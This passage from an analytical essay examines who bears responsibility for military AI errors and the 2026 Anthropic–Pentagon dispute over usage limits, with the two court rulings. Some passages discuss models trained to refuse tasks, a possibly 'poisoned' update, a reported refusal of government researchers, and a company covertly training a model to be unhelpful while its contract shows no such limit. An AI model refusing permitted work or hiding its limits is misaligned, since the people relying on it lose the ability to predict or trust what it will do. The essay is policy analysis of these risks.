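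Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is a low error rate, about one in 20,000. But there were only nine missile engagements, so the two shots at friendly aircraft were nearly a fifth of the eleven engagements. As with the missile-launcher classifier, the share was high because real targets were rare. The army chose to use the system in skies crowded with friendly aircraft, and the software's classification rules had not allowed for this.

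The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Crowe had recommended better displays for Aegis 17 years earlier. The Vincennes crew misread accurate data, while the Patriot crews trusted an incorrect classification. Having a person approve each shot may help with either kind of error, but only if that person can see the relevant information and has a realistic chance to question it.

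### Where the rules place the duty

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Their designs must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

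The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, including human-supervised ones that protect ships or bases from sudden attacks. Aegis and Patriot roughly fit this description, so the review might not cover a future system that makes the same mistakes. The directive also does not clearly cover software like Maven, which recommends targets to a person but does not fire weapons. And it assigns duties to Pentagon staff, so a company that ignored it would face contractual problems but no penalty under the directive itself.

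International law places responsibility mainly on states, which answer for what their armed forces do even when those forces exceed their orders. The Hague Convention of 1907 required a state that broke the rules of land warfare to pay compensation. A government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a contractor, because its own forces chose to use the contractor's product. But a state is liable only if it broke a rule, and a reasonable mistake made after proper precautions may not break one. Victims also usually depend on their own government to press the claim, as Iran did over Flight 655.

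Command responsibility holds individual commanders criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not transfer easily to autonomous weapons. In a chapter on human-AI teams, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2022) cites one proposed adaptation, under which commanders would need enough control over a weapon to meet their existing legal duties. They would have to understand its limits and restrict where and for how long it operates.

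The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on AI, does not fill the gap because it excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies or uses them. The drafters reasoned that defence is a matter for member states, and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. A company that sells a Paris bank software for screening job applicants will have to meet the act's requirements for high-risk systems, but it could sell the French army a targeting classifier without meeting them.

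### The responsibility gap

These rules assume that somebody is responsible for what a weapon does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm they do. He reasoned that we normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they know how it behaves and can control it. But a machine that learns changes the rules it follows as it operates, so eventually neither of them can predict what it will do.

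Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers three candidates for the blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict the choices of a machine that had learned from experience. The commander ordered it into action but did not control what it chose. The weapon cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

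The best reply is that the commander chose to take the risk. If he knew that the weapon sometimes attacked people who had surrendered, and he sent it to a place where many were surrendering, he is not innocent just because he could not predict which of them it would kill. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a similar argument about civil law, where a person can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm without having foreseen exactly how it would happen. When an AI agent is known to be unpredictable, the deployer should have considered that as part of the risk.

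This reply works less well when the commander did not know about the risk and could not reasonably have found out. Devitt's conditions for moral blame include knowing the situation, being able to intervene and being free to decide. If a classifier fails because of a flaw in training data that the commander has never seen, the commander may not meet the first two. The developer may not have known where the military would use the system. Each would then have been at most slightly careless, and perhaps neither deserves blame that seems proportionate to the deaths.

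Matthias's version of the problem does not fully fit many current models, because their weights stay fixed and they do not keep learning during use. The military can test the version it will deploy, although it will not find every rare failure. His argument is therefore more useful as a warning against weapons that keep learning in the field than as an excuse for people who deploy a fixed model without enough testing.

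### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where investigators blamed the operators even though confusing instruments had misled them.

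The early reports on the Vincennes followed this pattern. When some of Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors had misread the radar data under pressure, and that they, not Aegis, had been blamed. The article described the error accurately but did not explain why a trained crew might make it. The operators were closest to the mistake, while the engineers who designed the display and the officials who accepted it were far away and mostly anonymous.

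The official outcome fits Elish's idea less well, because Crowe and Carlucci excused the crew and blamed Iran. This did not make the manufacturers or senior officials answer for the display. Elish's argument can help us notice when an operator takes too much blame, but excusing the operator does not automatically shift the blame to the right people.

Devitt thinks that after a disaster involving AI, society is likely to punish operators and largely overlook the people who built and deployed the system. She calls such operators "cooked apples", good people whose organisation has put them in a position where they can hardly make good decisions. She draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from systemic collateral damage, meaning civilian deaths that result from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Crawford wants military organisations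 to bear moral responsibility for these deaths. Critics answer that an organisation cannot feel guilt. It can still pay compensation, change its procedures and remove the people who approved them.

Defenders of the existing rules can rightly say that, in principle, the commander and the state remain answerable whatever happens to the operator. This gives victims someone to hold responsible when they cannot identify the engineer. In practice, the United States took eight years to settle with Iran over Flight 655, and did not admit liability. It apologised and paid much sooner for the bombing of the Chinese embassy, which did not depend on an AI system. The difference suggests that governments' willingness to answer for a mistake depends on diplomacy at least as much as on who caused it.

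Devitt's chapter on advance control directives proposes deciding who is responsible before a system is used. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to choose. Commanders would work with an autonomous system in simulations and exercises, then record which actions they authorise and in what circumstances. Investigators could compare the system's actions with this record after an accident.

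Such a record would also help in a lawsuit under *Boyle* if it showed which failures the developer had disclosed and which settings the military had chosen. The proposal cannot anticipate every situation, and a commander under pressure might sign a directive without understanding it. The developer would also have to say plainly what its system should not be used for, and the military would have to decide whether to accept those limits.

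## May a developer limit how a military uses its AI?

A developer's usage policy is the set of contractual rules on what customers may do with its system. Anthropic's policy limited what the Pentagon could use Claude for, and the Pentagon accepted those limits for about two years. Early in 2026, the Pentagon decided that no AI supplier should set such limits. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, and the government tried to exclude the company from federal work. Two courts have ruled on that attempt, one in favor of Anthropic and the other in favor of the government.

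### Claude at the Pentagon

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out facts that are mostly undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, since March 2025. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret projects. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

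Military users had more freedom than ordinary customers. Their version of the policy let them analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds weapons development to the list. But the policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without a human decision.

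Anthropic could not enforce either limit by technical means. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but the company could not read the scores, and the scoring could not block anything. The company also could not see what officers asked Claude to do. If the military had broken the agreement, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from news reports.

### The "any lawful use" clause

The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract to buy AI services.

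Such a clause changes who decides what the military may do with the product, though it does not mean that the department plans to do everything the law allows. A supplier can forbid legal uses through a usage policy, but under the clause only the law can forbid a use. The department's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret that law.

The limits could also loosen without anyone renegotiating the contract. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, and a later defense secretary could rewrite it. A supplier who signs because the present rules seem sensible also accepts whatever rules replace them.

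Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract terms from 4 December to 4 March. Lin describes the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

### The February ultimatum

Both sides were less polite in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

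The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from working with the department, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

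Lin later pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier can be both, because an unreliable supplier does the most harm to a military that depends on it. But the threats still conflict, since one would have kept Claude in military systems and the other would have removed it. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped its threat to compel Anthropic's cooperation.

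Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said he could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

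The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic had to challenge one directly in an appeals court in Washington, while its challenge to the other went to Lin in California. Neither court was reviewing the other's decision.

Negotiations continued after the designations. The next day, 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic a "hostile party" in his memo behind the designation that Lin reviewed.

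### The department's case

Hegseth exaggerated when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", but the argument for the department does not depend on that charge. Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, and through him his defense secretary, but they cannot remove Amodei. If soldiers died because of one of Amodei's limits, the president would have to answer for a restriction he had not chosen and might have thought foolish. Feaver's principle that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong was meant to apply to their dealings with generals, but it seems at least as strong against a company, whose executives take no oath to the state.

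The practical argument is that a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do. Suppose a headquarters uses Claude to sort reports of an attack by 200 drones and assign weapons against them, and the attack is too fast for anyone to approve each shot. It is debatable whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare. The drones carry no people, but a piloted aircraft might be flying among them, and people can easily mistake one aircraft for another, as the crew of the Vincennes did. An officer should not have to work out what a contract means during the attack.

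Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic probably meant the exception as a concession, but it would give the company more influence over operations than a rigid rule would. A commander can plan around a fixed prohibition, but an exception that the supplier may grant or refuse involves the supplier in the operation. Michael therefore wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin correctly found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy, but this does not quite answer Michael, because the exception was part of how the policy would work.

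A staff that used models from six suppliers, each with its own prohibitions, would also have to plan around all six sets. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank sympathetic to the administration, Thayer (2026) describes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company that stays in the system and keeps conditions on it.

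The practical argument is weaker against a limit that is written into a contract but not enforced by the software. A breach of the usage policy would not have made Claude stop working, so in an emergency an officer could have gone ahead and left the legal dispute for later. The department could reply that it does not want officers to routinely break contracts, and that a cautious officer might wait for permission while the drones arrived.

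### Anthropic's case

Amodei put the case for limits most carefully in an email to Michael on 15 January. He wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that the company was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Each side would decide the matters it understands best, which is close to Huntington's division of labour, with an engineer taking the officer's role.

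Anthropic claimed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Engineers who have watched a model fail in testing are in a good position to judge this. Anthropic had also given the department little reason to fear obstruction. Apart from the dispute over the limits, it had received only positive feedback from its government customers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. In its brief to the Washington appeals court, Anthropic (2026) called the department's change of mind an "about-face".

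On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible", and that lawmakers had not planned for this. An agency that lawfully holds scattered records about millions of people may never have had enough analysts to read them together. A model could read them all and produce a file on each person's movements, friends and opinions, without the agency needing any new legal power. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore gives people little protection if lawmakers had relied on such work being impractical.

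The department's argument from accountability is also weakest here. Voters can punish a government for a war they can see, but they may never find out about a secret programme that watches them. If the programme helps officials identify and intimidate their opponents, it also damages the elections meant to hold those officials to account. Anthropic is not accountable to the public either, but a supplier's refusal at least makes one such programme harder to run.

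### Safety and democratic values

In his email, Amodei mentions only the first kind of reason, which concerns what the models can safely do. In his public statement of 26 February, he also says that in a narrow set of cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". One way to test whether these two kinds of reason can be separated is to imagine that the models improve.

Suppose tests showed that an autonomous weapon running on Claude attacked the wrong people half as often as trained soldiers do. If reliability were Anthropic's only concern, it should then drop the limit, or at least say what error rate it would accept. Now suppose Claude could compile files on every American without a single mistake. This would remove the safety objection to surveillance, which was that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but it would strengthen the political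 objection, because more accurate surveillance gives a government more power over people.

The limit on weapons currently rests mostly on concerns about reliability, while the limit on surveillance rests mostly on political ones. Anthropic's expertise supports the first limit much better than the second, because its engineers know how often Claude misreads an instruction but have no special authority on how much a democratic government should know about its citizens.

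Even the limit on weapons contains a value judgement, just as a classifier's threshold does. Anthropic can report the error rate as a matter of expertise, but when it calls that rate unacceptable, it is also judging how much the lives at risk should count.

The argument in the January email also doesn't justify a prohibition, because expertise normally entitles someone only to warn, and the person warned may still take the risk. An aircraft manufacturer publishes the speed above which a wing may fail, and an air force can decide in wartime to exceed it. If Anthropic wanted only to share what it knew about Claude, a blunt warning in the contract would have been enough and would have left the decision with the department.

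The best argument for Anthropic's limits is that without them it could be helping to kill people by mistake. The people an unreliable weapon kills by mistake have not agreed to take that risk, and a supplier who expects such deaths can reasonably refuse to contribute to them. Anthropic argued something similar in court, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode the purpose for which its founders had created it. A company can object on grounds of conscience without knowing more than its customer. Such an objection justifies declining to supply a product for a certain use, but it does not entitle Anthropic to decide whether the military may do the same thing with someone else's product.

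Anthropic's offer to help the department change suppliers is therefore important. Eisenhower's threat to go home in 1944 worked because nobody could replace him in time. Anthropic was more like an officer who states his objection and offers to resign, and Hegseth had told the company that there were other suppliers to choose from.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Its main claim was that the government had punished it for speaking in public, which the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same had Anthropic not spoken.

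Lin took much of her evidence of motive from the government's statements. When Hegseth announced the designation, he accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had increased because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The department had accepted the restrictions for two years while granting the company high security clearances. It had also told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. On that account, the department would have seen a risk even if Anthropic had signed, so the refusal to sign does not explain how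 it treated the company. Lin also found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until after the argument had become public. This weakens a possible defense of the department, that the refusal itself revealed Anthropic's character.

The department's technical case had changed too. Michael first claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that a model on the military's systems does not change and that the company cannot access it. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department decides whether to install it. The government produced no evidence against this and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the original mistake if anyone had asked it before the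 designation. The government's failure to ask was part of her reason for finding that it had denied Anthropic due process.

Lin also ruled that the designation did not fit the law the department had used, Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She read this as covering hidden attacks, not a company that argues openly about its terms. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Stimson made a similar mistake in 1945 when he relied on Arnold to tell him whether Arnold's bombing was precise.

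Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. If Hegseth had let the agreement lapse and bought from a competitor, he would probably have had little to defend in court. The actions she struck down went much further. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in national security, and the department conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

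### The appeals court's ruling

The department did better before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges worried about how predictable the technology was. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

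On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words give "manipulate" a sinister meaning. Katsas held that a person can manipulate something without bad motives, and that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product regardless of why. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. RedState reports that he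 thought Anthropic did so with "noble intentions" but called the manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk.

Henderson thought this stretched the law far beyond its purpose. Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, she argued, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, apparently because someone left out the word "not".)

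The majority relied on two incidents, which Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes as Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail during an operation.

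Lin had described what seem to be the same incidents and considered them minor. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a comment to another supplier. Anthropic submitted media reports that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

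The executive's remark supports the department's case more than Lin allowed, but less than the majority assumed. When a senior person at a supplier asks questions about a raid, officers may well wonder about the next one. But asking a question doesn't amount to refusing, and the company's chief executive had already answered the question.

The two courts can both be right about their statutes, since one statute refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person". Their conclusions on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, while Lin held that the government was punishing the company for criticism. They differ partly because they were judging different actions. A refused contract term is a good reason to stop buying Claude for the Pentagon, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance agency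 had to stop using it too. Yet Lin also found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliatory, and that designation was much closer in scope to the exclusion Katsas upheld. On that point, the judges drew opposite conclusions about the motives of the same officials in the same week.

Anthropic's victory in California has not restored its position at the Pentagon. Lin's permanent injunction stands, but so does the other exclusion. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep complying with that exclusion. Steptoe noted in October that the department had not yet posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

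### A promise on paper or a refusal in the model

The courts also emphasised different kinds of limit. Lin wrote that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

| | Limit in the contract | Limit trained into the model |
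|---|---|---|
| During an operation | An officer can ignore it | The model may refuse the task |
| How the military finds out about it | By reading the contract | By testing, if the tests cover the case |
| Removing it in a hurry | The officer breaks the contract | Someone has to install a different model |
| If the military gets around it | The developer may never know | The developer may never know |

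Katsas was right that a developer can turn the first kind of limit into the second. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The point about training is fair, since Anthropic could train the next Claude to refuse anything resembling targeting. The point about updates is less convincing, because the evidence before Lin was that Anthropic could not push anything onto the military's systems and that the department tested each new model first.

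Testing would probably expose a model that always refused to help with targeting, but it might miss a refusal that occurred once in 10,000 requests. So some of the majority's concern remains valid despite Lin's findings. That concern applies to every developer, though, since an accidental refusal is just as hard to find as a deliberate one. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

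A contractual limit poses little danger to a commander because he can break it, but for the same reason it gives Americans little protection from surveillance. A trained refusal would protect them better, at least until officials found a way around it, but it could also endanger soldiers in battle. The department punished Anthropic over limits that were, according to Lin's findings, the less dangerous kind.

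The appeals court's ruling may encourage suppliers to hide their limits. The government has now used a company's openly stated restrictions as evidence of a security risk. A less scrupulous company might sign the "any lawful use" clause and train its model to be unhelpful with tasks the company dislikes. That would be much worse for a commander, who couldn't learn of those limits from the contract.

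### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, hours after Hegseth had announced Anthropic's designation. *AI #158*, a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says the Pentagon let OpenAI decide on its own "safety stack" (the training and software that restrict what a model will do), let it refuse requests, and made concessions over surveillance. Mowshowitz concluded that the Pentagon had already stopped demanding "all lawful use" without exceptions, and that both sides wanted to keep the existing directive on autonomous weapons. He was sympathetic to Anthropic and was writing in the middle of the crisis, so his account should be treated with some caution.

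If he was right, the department accepted from OpenAI something similar in substance to what it had refused from Anthropic. The difference was in who appeared to be in charge. With a usage policy, the developer forbids the military certain uses. A safety stack only determines what the product will do, so the military keeps its formal authority and discovers the limits when the product doesn't do what it asks.

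Under Brooks's distinction between authority and control, a supplier that defers to the department on paper gives it authority. The department gets control only if the system advances its goals, and OpenAI's engineers would still decide which requests their model refuses. By Katsas's reasoning, refusals trained into OpenAI's models would also be manipulation, and a future secretary could treat them as a supply chain risk. The majority could reply that a secretary must also find a danger to national security, but he would have wide discretion in making that finding.

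Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff a few days later that operational decisions were not theirs to make. They might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." CNBC saw a partial transcript of the remarks, which Techdirt's *anthropic* page quotes. Techdirt was alarmed that an AI company would leave such decisions entirely to Hegseth.

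Altman's principle is the one Huntington applied to officers, and Amodei had said much the same about who makes military decisions. It is a sound rule for employees' opinions about particular wars, since few people would want a bombing campaign to depend on a vote at a software company. But it doesn't cover every way employees influence operations. Engineers also do so when they decide which requests a model refuses, or how confident it must be before it names a target, even if they never express a view about Iran.

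In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of "straight up lies" about it, though he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, which suggests that some OpenAI employees disagreed with the department's treatment of Anthropic. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and they presumably did not think that civilian control of the military was at stake.

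### Limits set by Congress

Congress could set the limits itself, and arguments from both sides support this. The department mainly objects that an unelected company was restricting officials who answer to the public. A law would come from legislators, whom voters can remove. Amodei's complaint about surveillance is that lawmakers did not foresee what AI makes possible, and Congress can update the law. If it banned the mass surveillance of Americans with AI, Anthropic could sign an "any lawful use" clause without giving up its limit, because that use would be illegal.

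A law would also bind every supplier. As long as each company sets its own terms, the department can look for the company with the fewest objections, and a refusal by Anthropic may change only which company gets the contract. Soldiers would benefit too, because they would learn one set of rules instead of one for each model.

Writing the law would be harder than agreeing that Congress should write it. "Mass surveillance" could mean reading the private messages of millions of people, or buying the location records that phone apps already sell. Congress would have to decide how a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would treat defensive systems like Aegis and Patriot, which may have only seconds to react. It would also have to account for models that improve every few months, because a limit that is wise for a model that errs once in a hundred cases may not be for one that errs once in a million.

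Congress could deal with the last problem by having engineers measure a system's error rate and deciding for itself what rate is acceptable. It might forbid autonomous attacks on people until independent tests showed that a system did not exceed the legal maximum, and require the president to report any exception. Anthropic would supply evidence about Claude, and the department about the places where it meant to fight. An elected official would hold the power to grant exceptions, which caused much suspicion when Anthropic claimed it. The War Cabinet used a similar arrangement for the French railway yards in 1944.

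The 1944 rule worked because ministers could see where the bombers were going, but Congress might not find out how the military was using Claude on a classified network. Members had trouble getting even basic information about the war with Iran, and a president can veto a bill that restricts him. Defenders of Anthropic's limits argue that a company should not have to take part in something it thinks wrong while it waits for legislation that may never pass. That is a good reason to let a developer refuse a sale, but it does little to justify relying on developers to protect the public in the long run, since their terms can change with their owners or their need for money.

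Congress could more easily change the supply chain law that the two courts read differently. If it put the word "adversary" into the 2018 act, as it did in Section 3252, a supplier could openly state limits on the use of its AI without being legally treated as a security threat. The department could still refuse to buy from that supplier.
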